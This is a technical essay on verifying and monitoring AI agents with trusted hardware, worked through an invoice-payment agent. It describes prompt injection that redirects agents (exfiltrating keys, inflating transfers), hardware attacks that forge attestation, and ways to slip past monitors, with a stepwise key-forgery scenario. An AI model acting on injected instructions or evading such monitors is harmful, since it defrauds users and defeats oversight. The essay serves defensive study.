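In an example from the Trusted Computing Group, a government forces a cloud provider to run a compromised version. Without such a statement, customers would see that version's hash but could not tell that anything was wrong.

The statement applies to only one version, which makes urgent fixes difficult. Meta sometimes receives a security fix that it may not publish for a period, typically up to 90 days. Hess and colleagues recommend that an independent reviewer examine these changes and publicly report the result. The invoice agent's bank could similarly require a same-day review of the changed lines and a full audit later. The agent company should keep urgent fixes small, since the reviewer would read only a few changes.

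Reviewers also have to examine the program that checks the evidence. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp had accepted a machine's self-reported firmware version without comparing it with AMD's signed certificate. A machine running old, compromised firmware could have reported a newer version. Meta fixed this, but a reviewer who had read only the code inside the TEE would have missed it.

The grant-evaluation design produces a signed record of each decision, containing the result and hashes of the original document, the cleaned-up text that the model read, the model, and the scoring rules. An appeals board could use this record to check that nobody had removed pages from a proposal. The furniture maker could use a similar record to check which text the model had read before approving a disputed invoice.

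### Why a proof about code doesn't identify the running agent

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. In principle, the agent company could use one in place of an auditor, to prove a statement such as this:

"There is a program with hash h, and it never signs a payment without a purchase order."

The bank would learn something about the secret program without reading it. But the statement is about a file, and it would still be true if the company deleted the file or never ran it. The company could give the bank this proof and then start a different program with the signing key.

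Hardware evidence supplies the missing link:

"The machine that holds key K loaded the program with hash h, and signed this statement after receiving nonce n."

The bank needs both statements, with the same h. The first describes what the program does, and the second ties that program to the key that signs the payments. An auditor's statement has the same limitation as the proof, so it also needs hardware evidence.

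A company could instead prove for each run that a specific program produced a specific payment request from a given invoice. This is closer to what the bank wants, but it doesn't show that the program is running now or that it has sole control of the key. The company could also run the program on several versions of an invoice and submit only the result it preferred.

### VET: proving outputs without trusting the host

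*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes Verifiable Execution Traces (VET), a way to authenticate an agent's output even if its host is dishonest. One motive was that some developers had impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

VET gives each agent an identity document that lists its language model, its tools, and the method for verifying each of them. The hash of this document is the agent's identifier. With every output, the host supplies a trace of the steps that led to it and a proof for each step. Grigor and colleagues show that the combined proof is sound against any attacker whom all the individual methods can resist, so the whole trace is only as reliable as its weakest method. They compare six:

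| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Estimated time compared with no proof | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE on the agent's machine | The chip maker and the TEE | 1–1.3 times | Models and tools that run locally |
| TEE proxy | The chip maker, the TEE and the outside service | About the same | Public data, such as prices |
| Web Proof | A notary and the outside service | 2–5 times | Calls that contain secrets |
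| Cryptographic proof | Only the cryptography | 100–10,000 times | Very small programs |
| Repetition by a committee | An honest majority | One full run per member | Small programs that always give the same answer |
| Repetition only after a challenge | An honest majority and somebody who will object | About the same if nobody objects | Programs that always give the same answer |

A TEE proxy passes requests to an outside service and signs a record of them, so it sees their contents. A Web Proof avoids this by having a second party, the notary, help run the encrypted connection:

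1. The host and the notary open the connection together. Neither can complete it alone.
2. The host can read the messages, but the notary can't.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the full conversation, which prevents the host from changing it later.
4. The host shows the verifier the relevant parts and hides others, such as its API key.

Grigor and colleagues timed calls to five models that were available in 2025. Each call sent 500 bytes and received about 1,000:

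| Model | No proof | TEE proxy | Web Proof, 1st message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

Web Proofs reportedly cost less than three times as much as a direct call, typically. This held for the first message, but by the 32nd the cost had passed three times that of a direct call for every model except Sonnet. Each request repeats the whole conversation so far, so there is more to prove every time. Summarising older messages would reduce the amount to prove. A cryptographic proof for a neural network with only 61,000 parameters took about 15 seconds, so this method is far too slow for a modern language model.

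They also built a trading agent that fetches prices through a TEE proxy and uses Web Proofs for its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. An authenticated decision took 5.8 seconds, or 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through the proxy. Either time would be fast enough for paying invoices.

VET could show the bank that a particular model had recommended a payment. But with a Web Proof the host still reads every message, so VET addresses alteration but does little for secrecy. It also relies on the model's provider being honest. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a host can withhold, delay or choose among results, or replay old proofs, and they leave full independence from the host to future work. For the invoice agent, VET would be most useful for calls from inside the TEE to a provider that offers no attestation. The agent's own measured code could check the proof.

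### What the operators can still do

Even if all six conditions hold, the cloud provider can turn the machine off. TEE_HEE's developers said that they could "pull the power plug". Being able to stop an agent can be useful. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency technology. The furniture maker will also want somebody to be able to stop a faulty invoice agent immediately.

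The provider can also slow the agent by giving it less processing time or delaying its messages. The furniture maker might then miss a discount for early payment. Discarding selected messages is more harmful. Suppose the agent notices that a supplier's account number has changed and sends the furniture maker a warning. The operator can't read or change the encrypted message, but can discard it. If the agent instead sends a signed, numbered report every hour, the furniture maker can treat a missing report as a warning.

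An operator can give the agent false information without altering its memory. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that a trusted program can guarantee that data came from the right source, but not that the data is true. If the agent company can edit the purchase-order database, it can create an order to match a false invoice. The furniture maker should therefore control that database.

Time is another input. If the payment core allows €50,000 a day, a provider that controls the clock could move it past midnight, and the core would allow another €50,000. Meta's machines fetch authenticated time from the network when they boot, then keep time with a processor counter that the hypervisor can't influence. The bank can also enforce the daily limit with its own clock.

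An operator can still restore an old disk, and the trusted counter that reveals this can also limit repeated attempts. A language model may answer differently each time it reads the same invoice. If the chance that it approves a certain false invoice is 2%, and the operator can restart it and try 50 times, the chance of at least one approval is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

The payment core should record the first decision on each invoice and require a person to approve any second attempt.

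The operator also chooses which approved version to start. If the bank accepts versions 1.4 and 1.5, a dishonest operator will choose whichever is easier to exploit. The bank should remove a version from its list as soon as it no longer wants that version to run.

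## When the hardware itself is attacked

The claim that neither operator can read the invoice agent depends on a processor in the cloud provider's building. Staff there can open the case, swap a memory module or install different firmware. If the agent company owns its server, its engineers can do the same, with no time limit. Outside attackers rarely get physical access, so hardware attacks matter most when the bank wants to keep the operator out.

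### What the chip makers promise

AMD and Intel promise protection against the host's software, but not against someone who tampers with the wiring. In 2025, researchers attached a device to a server's memory and extracted secrets from running TEEs. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no mitigation, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) took the same position. The Hacker News (2025) reported that, after a similar attack, Intel advised customers to keep servers on secure premises and choose cloud providers with independent physical security.

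AMD also excludes many side channels. Its *TDXRay* notice concerns a way for the host to trace which parts of memory a virtual machine uses. AMD considers such techniques known and out of scope, and advises programmers to use constant-time algorithms, whose timing doesn't depend on secret data. The agent company would have to write the payment core this way itself.

AMD's stated threat model treats the host's start-up firmware as untrusted, so an attack through that firmware defeats a protection AMD has promised. The bank can generally expect a fix for an attack that uses only software, but not for one that requires physical access to the machine.

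### The main attacks, 2024 to 2026

Most of the physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. They exploit a compromise in how current server TEEs encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* explains that the same data at the same address is encrypted the same way every time, so an observer can recognise repeated values. In the WireTap attack, researchers used this to build a dictionary that maps encrypted values to the original ones (Intel, 2025). An older version of SGX for PCs varied the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance.

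The processor also cannot tell whether encrypted data is current. In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built an interposer that makes the memory ignore selected writes. If the furniture maker lowered its payment limit from €50,000 to €10,000 and an interposer suppressed that write, the agent would keep reading €50,000, and the old value would decrypt without an error. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this is the first active interposer attack to work on DDR5, the memory in today's cloud servers. Earlier DDR5 interposers were passive, meaning they could observe memory traffic but not alter it.

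Other attacks need no interposer. A modern server processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by an interconnect, which AMD calls the Infinity Fabric. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* describes how a malicious host can misroute traffic on it. In one such attack, Mior, the security processor's writes to its table of memory permissions end up somewhere else, and the machine then starts normally with part of its protection missing. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that this worked in all 1,000 attempts. *RMPocalypse* (2025) had already corrupted the same table on every generation of AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP.

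In the table, "host control" means control of the hypervisor and, in some cases, the start-up firmware. Where a fix is unconfirmed, the bank should check AMD's advisories before accepting the processor.

| Attack | Platform | Access needed | Equipment | What it exposed | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | Host control; a memory module that misreports its size | About $10 | Protected memory; false measurements | Fixed with a start-up check for memory aliases |
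| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, on DDR4 | Host control; interposer | Under $50 | Enclave memory; false measurements | Out of scope; no software or firmware fix possible |
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX on DDR4 | Interposer | About $1,000 | Attestation key | Out of scope; not fixed |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, on DDR5 | Host control; interposer | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; other secret keys on AMD | Out of scope; not fixed |
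| StackWarp, January 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Host control | None | Attacker's code runs inside the virtual machine | Microcode patch |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Host control | None | Memory, to read and change; false evidence | Fixed |
| BadFuse, May 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan | Software only | None | Root seed of the attestation keys | Fix unconfirmed |
| BreakFAST, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Host control | None | Security processor tricked into harmful writes | Fix unconfirmed |
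| Staleus, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Host control | None | Memory, to read and change | Fix unconfirmed |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, on DDR5 | Host control; one brief visit to fit an interposer | $159 | On TDX, memory and false measurements | Physical attacks out of scope; a stronger TDX mode stops only part of it |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Host control | None | Register contents, including a disk key | Microcode dated August; platform firmware planned for November |
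| Mior, November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Host control; a device such as a graphics card | None beyond the card | Memory, to read and change; false evidence | Security firmware dated August; platform firmware planned for December |

The costs for Battering RAM and WireTap come from Keysight (2025), which sells electronic test equipment, and the cost for TEE.fail comes from The Hacker News (2025). These figures cover parts but not the months of research. However, the DDRop team has published its board designs and firmware, so anyone repeating the attack needs much less skill.

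AMD appears more often than Intel in this section, but that doesn't make Intel safer in every respect. *Staleus* (2026) found that Intel TDX and Arm CCA were not vulnerable to that attack. However, Intel does not document how it checks its interconnect, so outsiders have found it much harder to test.

### Reading one agent's memory

With Skyfall, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine. A cloud provider that did this to the invoice agent could read its record of payments and might also get the signing key. The provider could then pay itself from the furniture maker's account until somebody noticed.

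The bank's checks would not reveal the theft. In *STALEUS*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) read and changed the memory of a virtual machine that had fully passed attestation. De Meulemeester and colleagues switched a TDX virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory, and restored the original settings. The machine's later attestation evidence would again show debugging as off.

Still, the attacker gets only what is on that machine. He has to reach every agent's machine to steal from all ten of the agent company's customers. Once the company has moved an agent to uncompromised hardware and replaced its keys and passwords, the stolen ones are useless.

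### Stealing the key that signs the evidence

The processor's attestation key is far more valuable to an attacker, because whoever holds it can forge evidence for machines that have no protection. According to *TEE Anchor*, Intel's design keeps this key in main memory, so an attack that reads memory can obtain it. AMD keeps it inside the security processor, where a memory interposer can't read it. But in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), researchers used software alone to extract the seed from which EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys.

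Suppose an engineer at the agent company buys a used Intel server of an approved model and extracts its attestation key at home. He could then proceed as follows:

1. He creates a payment key on his laptop and writes a report that contains the measurement of payment core 1.5, the furniture maker's launch parameters, current firmware versions and a hash of his own public key.
2. He signs the report with the stolen attestation key and sends it to the credential authority.
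3. The authority finds a valid chain to Intel's root and an approved measurement. The agent company has to confirm that the key belongs to the current agent, and he works there, so he supplies the confirmation.
4. The authority issues a certificate in the invoice agent's name. The key broker sends his laptop the accounting system's password and the key to the payment records.
5. Before a large payment, the bank sends a nonce and asks for new evidence. He signs that too.

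The laptop is not running an approved payment core, so nothing there compares invoices with purchase orders. Asking for new evidence would have protected the bank from a dishonest credential authority, but it does not help here. The engineer could use the same stolen key to impersonate the other nine customers' agents, or another company's agents at another bank.

The Mior, BadRAM and DDRop attacks fall between these two kinds of damage, because they can make a genuine processor sign a false measurement but leave its key in the chip. The engineer could use one to run his altered agent, but he would need to keep the tampered machine running, whereas with the key itself he could use any computer.

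If an attacker can forge the processor's attestation evidence, the GPU's evidence can become unreliable too. SecurityWeek reports that attestation keys stolen with TEE.fail can compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing. The verifier relies on measured software in the virtual machine to confirm which GPU is attached. An attacker who forges the virtual machine's evidence may not be running that software, and can add a genuine report from a GPU that never receives the invoices.

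### New firmware and revoked keys

Firmware updates are the normal response to software attacks. The bank raises its minimum version, and unpatched machines stop passing attestation. The bank then has to trust the chip maker to have fixed the flaw and the server makers to deliver the update, which can take months. AMD's security firmware for Mior is dated 12 August 2026, but AMD planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December, a month after the researchers published. The bank's lower limit for unpatched machines would apply during such a gap, but the bank might have to guess which processors to apply it to, because the Mior team tested only one Zen 5 chip and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

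Attestation keys also change with the firmware version, so the bank will reject a key stolen under the old version once it raises its minimum version. This protects the bank if the thief had access to the machine only once, but a thief who owns the machine can install the update and extract the new key. Raising the minimum also doesn't help against someone who has the seed from a Milan processor, because they can use it to derive the key for the newest firmware. For payments, the bank should probably refuse Milan processors unless AMD can show that the seed is safe.

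Revocation restores trust in evidence from the other chips by excluding the one whose key has leaked. Somebody must first discover the theft and report it to the chip maker, which then needs time to update its revocation list. The stolen key may never be added to the list if the thief uses it sparingly.

### Machines in a known data centre

Interposers require access to the machine, so the bank could choose to accept only machines in a guarded building. But ordinary attestation evidence doesn't show where a machine is. SC Media attributes diversion attacks on attested connections to the same omission.

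*TEE Anchor* proposes a certificate from whoever manages the machine. When a data-centre company installs a server, it reads the processor's unique number from data that the chip maker has signed, and issues a certificate for that number. The bank's verifier checks the agent's evidence as usual, then checks that the company's certificate contains the same number. The engineer's forged report fails because Intel's certificate ties his stolen key to the number of the server in his home, and no data-centre company has certified that server. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The company can also withdraw its certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

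There are several alternatives:

- AMD can issue a registered cloud provider its own attestation keys, which show that evidence came from that provider. This works only with SEV-SNP.
- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements resemble *TEE Anchor* and are open to any owner, but cover only SGX and TDX.
- Data Center Execution Assurance connects the evidence to a TPM that the cloud provider certifies. A TPM signature takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds, and the TPM is one more component to attack.

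All of these identify the organisation responsible for a machine rather than the machine's location. If the organisation sells a server and forgets to revoke its certificate, the buyer gets a certified machine. *TEE Anchor* also leaves attackers who can reach the organisation's own servers out of its threat model. An insider who extracted a key from a certified server could use it elsewhere until the organisation revoked the certificate.

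The bank must therefore trust whoever guards the building. If that is the cloud provider, the bank again relies on the party it wanted to exclude, but now only to control its doors and keep an accurate list. The arrangement makes more sense if the agent company owns the server and an independent firm runs the building, because that firm would gain nothing from a false invoice.

### Two makers and divided keys

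Requiring evidence from two chip makers helps only if an attacker has to defeat both. The usual combination of processor and GPU reports doesn't ensure this, because the GPU's protection depends on the processor's. A stronger arrangement would run one payment core on an Intel machine and another on an AMD machine, and have the bank require both signatures. The bank would then trust that nobody can break both designs at once.

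The machines also need different operators. Suppose each has a 2% chance of compromise in a given year. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both machines fall is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

If both machines are in the same rack, one technician with an interposer can reach both, and the chance may be close to 2% again.

Instead of using two keys, the agent company can divide one key so that any two of three machines can sign. In a toy version, the secret is 7, and each machine gets one value of

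f(x) = 7 + 5x mod 23.

The shares are f(1) = 12, f(2) = 17 and f(3) = 22. Anyone with the first two can see that the values rise by 5 and subtract 5 from 12 to get the secret, 7. Someone with only the first share learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret fits that share with some slope. Real systems use much larger numbers, and the machines can create a signature together without assembling the key in one place.

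One cloud provider could run the first machine, a competitor the second, and the furniture maker the third. Each machine has to check the invoice against the purchase order before it helps to sign. Otherwise, an attacker who controls one machine could get a fraudulent payment signed by sending a request to another. The bank then has to trust that no two of the three operators will collude, which seems easier than trusting one cloud provider completely. This setup needs more hardware, slows payments, and stops them entirely while two machines are down.

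### Recovering from a breach

Suppose the bank learns that a processor running the invoice agent was vulnerable for three months. The bank and the agent company can block the old key, replace every secret the agent held, and review past payments, as with the flaw in version 1.4. But they have to deal with the hardware before the agent creates a new key, because a key created on a vulnerable machine may leak too. If the flaw has a fix, the cloud provider installs it. If somebody may have tampered with the machine, the agent company moves the agent to another one.

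If a chip's attestation key may have leaked, the authority should find every credential it issued on evidence from that chip, not just this agent's. It can do this only if it recorded the chip's number each time it issued a credential. Two agents reporting the same number while supposedly running in different cities would be an obvious sign of forgery.

A company that buys used servers should also clear them before use. *TEE Anchor* mentions a factory reset for SGX that removes platform data a previous owner could have kept to forge evidence. A reset doesn't remove an interposer, so somebody also has to check inside the case for one.

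### Does attestation still bind the operator?

On an ordinary rented machine, an administrator can copy the invoice agent's memory from his desk with a few commands. To do the same to an up-to-date TEE, he needs either an attack that AMD or Intel hasn't fixed or a visit to the rack. The visit is a bigger obstacle than the $159, because the door records may show it and a colleague could find the interposer. Attestation also leaves no customer worse off. The Mior team notes in The Hacker News that customers using ordinary virtual machines already have to trust the host, so Mior gives an attacker nothing new against those machines.

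Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, is less reassured. He relays an account that TEE.fail takes three minutes and leaves the affected protections untrustworthy. De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that such attacks shouldn't be dismissed as merely physical, because customers buy confidential computing to protect data even from the cloud provider. The threats they list include technicians with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, and governments that can compel access. A hardware owner also has time to practise, can repeat the attack after every update, and has no colleague who might report it.

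I doubt one answer suits every deployment, so the bank should ask how many people would have to cooperate in a fraud. At a large cloud provider, stealing through invoices capped at €10,000 would take several people and put the provider's whole business at risk, so the bank can give the evidence considerable weight. If the agent company keeps the server in its own office, one determined engineer could commit the fraud alone. The bank should then treat the evidence as protection against mistakes and otherwise rely on the contract, or require a second signature from elsewhere.

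Forough and colleagues treat malicious infrastructure operators as a single class of adversary. For hardware attacks, it is more useful to separate them by their access to the machine:

| Adversary | What attestation offers | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Strong protection: he cannot pass off altered code or use a copied certificate | Forgery with an attestation key from hardware he owns, unless the bank checks who manages the machine; bugs in approved code |
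| Rogue administrator | Good protection against access through software, if the firmware is current | A newly found flaw, or a visit to the rack |
| Cloud provider | Cheating becomes more expensive and involves more people | It can fit an interposer and certify the machine itself; dividing the key among providers helps |
| Owner of the machine, such as an agent company with its own server | Detection of mistakes and casual tampering | Key theft at leisure; the bank needs a guarded building or a second signer |
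| State | Little if it can order entry to the building or put pressure on the chip maker; more if the key is divided among countries | Secret access to the machine; forged evidence with the chip maker's help |

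## Keeping the claim true after launch

Suppose nobody attacks the hardware, and the invoice agent passes every check when it starts on Monday at nine. The bank then knows which code, prompt and settings the machine loaded at startup. When the agent asks for a payment on Thursday afternoon, a lot may have changed since those checks.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which something changes after it is checked but before someone relies on the check. Mihalcea notes that evidence from the start of a connection reflects the machine's state only at that moment, and may stop being true before the connection closes. Ideally, the bank could confirm that every later change followed a policy it accepts, but Mihalcea knows of no current system that guarantees this. Frequent checks shorten the time a change can go unnoticed but can't eliminate it, because a change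 can always happen just after a check.

The gap is wider for an agent than for a payroll service, because an agent's behaviour can also change through its ordinary work.

### Changes that leave the measurements alone

Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication*, point out that an agent's models, tools, policies and run-time context can change often and unpredictably during one long connection. The invoice agent could change in at least four ways:

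- A supplier hides an instruction in an invoice, and the model starts proposing payments to another account.
- The purchase-order server adds a tool that edits orders. If the agent fetches its tool list every morning, the model can use the new tool at once.
- On Tuesday the agent reads a fraudulent letter and saves a note that a supplier has changed banks. On Thursday it relies on the note.
- The agent writes a short script to read an odd spreadsheet, then runs it. Nobody has reviewed the script.

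The launch measurement stays the same in all four cases. Measured software could hash tool lists and scripts as they load. But the invoice and the note are data, and the bank cannot have an expected hash for an invoice that nobody has sent yet. Spina and colleagues consider such hidden instructions, usually called prompt injection, outside the scope of infrastructure attestation. They also exclude attacks that alter only a program's data, such as the flag that marks a user as an administrator.

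### How long a change can go unnoticed

Suppose the credential authority checks the agent again at every renewal, and renewals are a time T apart. A change that happens a time u after one renewal lasts until the next, which is T − u. If the change is equally likely at any moment, u is T/2 on average, so the average exposure is

T − T/2 = T/2.

That is 12 hours with daily renewal and 5 minutes with ten-minute renewal. An agent that makes 40 payments a day, evenly spread around the clock, would make about 20 in 12 hours. In 5 minutes, it would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of making one.

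An attacker who knows the schedule can go undetected for longer than average by acting just after a renewal. The attacker may also restore the original file before the next renewal, so that the check finds nothing wrong. Checking at random times makes both harder.

An old credential can also remain valid after a failed check. Spina and colleagues recommend that credentials last at most two to three times the interval between checks. If checks run every minute and credentials last three minutes, a credential issued just before a failed check still works for almost three minutes afterward, unless the bank blocks it.

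Renewal detects a change only if it affects something the machine measures again. An AMD processor can sign a new report every ten minutes, but the launch digest in each report still describes what was loaded at launch. A hidden instruction to make payments can therefore keep working through each renewal, until the text leaves the agent's context and memory or somebody notices the payments. Frequent renewal is still worthwhile because the authority applies its latest lists of approved versions and revoked keys each time.

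### New evidence before a payment

The bank can also ask for new evidence just before a large payment. Mihalcea wants the agent to be able to provide it without a full new TLS handshake. This evidence should cover whatever affects the agent's behaviour now, such as its enabled capabilities, policy settings and permissions. Spina and colleagues want the relying party to be able to demand an unscheduled check, for example after a warning about a new attack.

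The bank can tie the evidence to the payment as well as to the moment. The payment core would have the processor sign

H(nonce, public key, payment request).

Nobody could then use that evidence to support a different payment. Producing evidence took about a second in the TDX measurements on Contrast. That delay hardly matters when paying a supplier, but it would annoy the owner of an agent that makes hundreds of tiny purchases an hour. The bank might therefore require evidence only for payments above €5,000. A thief could avoid that check by requesting €4,900 several times, so the bank should also track the total paid since the last check.

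### Recording changes as they happen

New evidence is much more useful if it includes changes since launch. Before the agent starts using a new tool list, its measured software can hash the list and extend a run-time register with it. In the toy example from the section on launch measurement, the register ended at 144. If the new tool list has a hash value of 30, the register becomes

31 × 144 + 30 = 4,494, which leaves 506.

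A bank that expects 144 will notice the change. If an engineer removes the tool an hour later, the register does not go back to 144, because software can only add entries. A verifier that hashed only the current tool list would miss this temporary change.

The software has to extend the register before it loads the new list, or the agent could use the tool before anything has recorded it. The software must also be the only way to load tools. If the agent can fetch a tool description by itself, the register will stay at 144 while the agent uses the tool.

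The register suits things that change rarely and that somebody can approve, such as tools, prompts, policies and adapters. If an agent that reads 200 invoices a day recorded each one, it would add 1,000 entries in a working week, and the bank would have no expected value for any of them.

### Checking the machine every minute

Spina and colleagues propose what they call continuous attestation in their May 2026 draft. Besides checking the platform and the software image, a program inside the TEE collects run-time evidence at regular intervals, every 60 seconds by default. It covers:

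- hashes of the tables that direct system calls (programs' requests to the kernel) and hardware interrupts;
- the kernel modules now loaded;
- programs that have started since boot;
- outgoing network connections;
- the usual pattern of system calls for each program.

A second program, inside the TEE or right next to it, compares this evidence with the expected values. It publishes only a signed verdict of pass, alert or fail, so the raw evidence stays private and the machine does not have to export gigabytes of kernel memory every minute. The bank has to trust this second program. If it is badly configured, it could pass anything, so the draft recommends measuring its settings too.

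After a failure, the key service stops releasing keys, the credential authority stops renewing the credential, and the operator starts a replacement machine instead of repairing the old one. Silence for two intervals also counts as a failure, because otherwise an operator could hide a bad verdict by blocking the message. The bank must also act on the verdict, because the agent still has the keys it received before the failure.

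This would probably catch an engineer who opened a command shell on the invoice agent's machine, or a script that contacted an unknown server. It would miss a payment to the wrong account, because the usual program would send it to the bank's usual address. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who stays within the normal pattern goes undetected. Some ways of redirecting kernel functions also go undetected unless the implementation checks for them specifically.

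The draft reports no tests, and it leaves an open-source reference implementation and rules for agents that attest to each other to future work.

### Watching what an agent does

*Attestation is All You Need* does have measurements. Its system, AEGIS, is designed for research computing clusters, where agents working for different people share files and machines. The main threat is an agent that has valid credentials but is following an attacker's instructions.

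Each agent gets a profile of what its job requires: files, network addresses, tools, amounts of data and project boundaries. The user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model derive it from the task description. AEGIS then repeats three steps, every second by default:

1. A collector on the machine records the files the agent opens, the data it reads and writes, its connections and the programs it starts. The collector signs the record.
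2. A central verifier compares the record with the profile and with the records of other agents.
3. If the verifier finds a violation, the cluster's scheduler slows the job, removes its access to shared files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials, depending on how serious the violation is.

The comparison between agents is meant to catch cases where one hijacked agent leaves data in a shared folder for another to send out, which can happen even though each agent looks harmless when viewed alone.

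The researchers tried four attacks, three times each. The malicious instructions came from a shared data file, a neighbouring job's temporary files, a compromised tool, or a pair of cooperating agents. AEGIS caught all 12. The median delay was 0.05 seconds with checks every 0.1 seconds, 0.5 seconds with checks every second, and 5 seconds with checks every 10 seconds. These delays match T/2, but partly because the researchers launched each attack halfway through an interval. Everything after the end of the interval took less than a millisecond, which is the useful finding.

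The verifier used about 0.04% of processor time at the one-second setting. The collector's overhead was more noticeable in stress tests that repeated one operation continuously, where opening files took 24% longer and reading them took 28% longer.

Half a second is too slow to protect a signing key. By then, the agents had sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack, and a 256-bit key is 32 bytes. This is another reason to keep the invoice agent's key in the payment core, where the model cannot reach it.

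In separate simulated tests, AEGIS caught the compromised tool only when it also searched for known attack phrases, which an attacker might avoid by rewording. It raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions, but with so few, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. AEGIS also works only if the kernel, the collector and the scheduler can be trusted. On an ordinary cluster the operator controls all three, so AEGIS protects the operator from a hijacked agent but gives much less protection to an outsider such as the bank. To rely on the records, the bank would want the collector and its kernel to run inside a measured TEE.

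### Rules that the agent cannot bypass

A checker between the agent and its tools can refuse an action before it happens, whereas a monitor reacts afterwards. Omega, by Bodea and colleagues, has such a checker in its platform software, outside the agent's memory. Every call to a tool or another agent goes through the checker. A policy can restrict which servers and functions the agent uses, which values it passes and how many times it calls a function. It can also require the user's permission.

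For example, a shopping agent might read hidden text stating that guitars must always be bought in pairs. If the policy allows only one purchase, the second purchase call fails even if the model follows the text.

Bodea and colleagues tested five kinds of attack, each with 20 user requests, using GPT-OSS-120B and simulated tools. They repeated the tests ten times. The tools reported any malicious call, because a language model had proved imprecise at judging the outcome.

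| Attack | Example | Success without a policy | Success with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Email the user's API keys to a stranger | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeated calls | Buy a second guitar | 90% | 0% |
| Forbidden resources | Read a file outside the task | 100% | 0% |
| Privilege escalation | Show the user's credentials | 99.5% | 0% |
| Altered task | Add $1,000 to a transfer of $125 | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

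A policy check took 39.8 milliseconds, compared with about 1.67 seconds for a request to the model.

The researchers wrote both the attacks and a policy for each one, so the zeros show that the checker enforces its rules. A company still has to think of the right rules before an attacker finds a gap. The last zero also depends on a person noticing that $125 has become $1,125. Because the prototype doesn't separate privilege levels, a hostile agent might also be able to tamper with the checker.

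Blocking an attack also doesn't guarantee that the agent will complete its task. GPT-OSS-120B made the correct tool call for 99% of requests under normal conditions and 71.2% with malicious text in its context. With the policy switched on, the latter figure rose to 81%, because the model received an error message and could try something else. For a small DeepSeek model, the corresponding figures were 76%, 18.3% and 27.3%. A dishonest supplier who cannot steal from the furniture maker might still prevent the agent from paying other suppliers.

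The invoice agent's payment core is a checker too, and it could catch the extra $1,000 without asking anybody.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

Some requirements, such as avoiding dangerous advice or false statements, are hard to write as rules about tool calls. Developers often use a guardrail for these, a program that reviews an agent's inputs and outputs and is frequently a language model itself. But someone using another company's agent cannot see whether the guardrail is switched on.

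*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* offers a way to prove it while keeping the agent secret:

1. The developer starts an enclave with a public program that contains the guardrail. The TEE measures this program.
2. The program loads the developer's private agent, which the TEE does not measure.
3. The program sends the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the guardrail.
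4. For each answer, the TEE signs the program's measurement together with H(question, answer).
5. The user calculates the expected measurement from the public source code, then checks the measurement, the hash and the signature.

If everything matches, the user knows that this exact guardrail ran when the agent produced this answer, without learning anything about the private prompts.

The researchers built the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an Amazon Nitro Enclave and called GPT-5.1 over the network. Inside the enclave, a local server was the only route to the model, so the agent's requests had to pass the guardrail. They tested Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which searches the web to check factual claims.

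| Step | Without a TEE | With proof | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Answer, same test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 27.8% |
| Answer, same test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Signing took another 98 milliseconds, and checking the proof took 5. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary machine that could run OpenClaw, mainly because the whole enclave has to fit in memory. The checks detected all 210 simulated frauds, of which 10 had altered guardrail code, 100 had an altered signed document and 100 had an altered answer.

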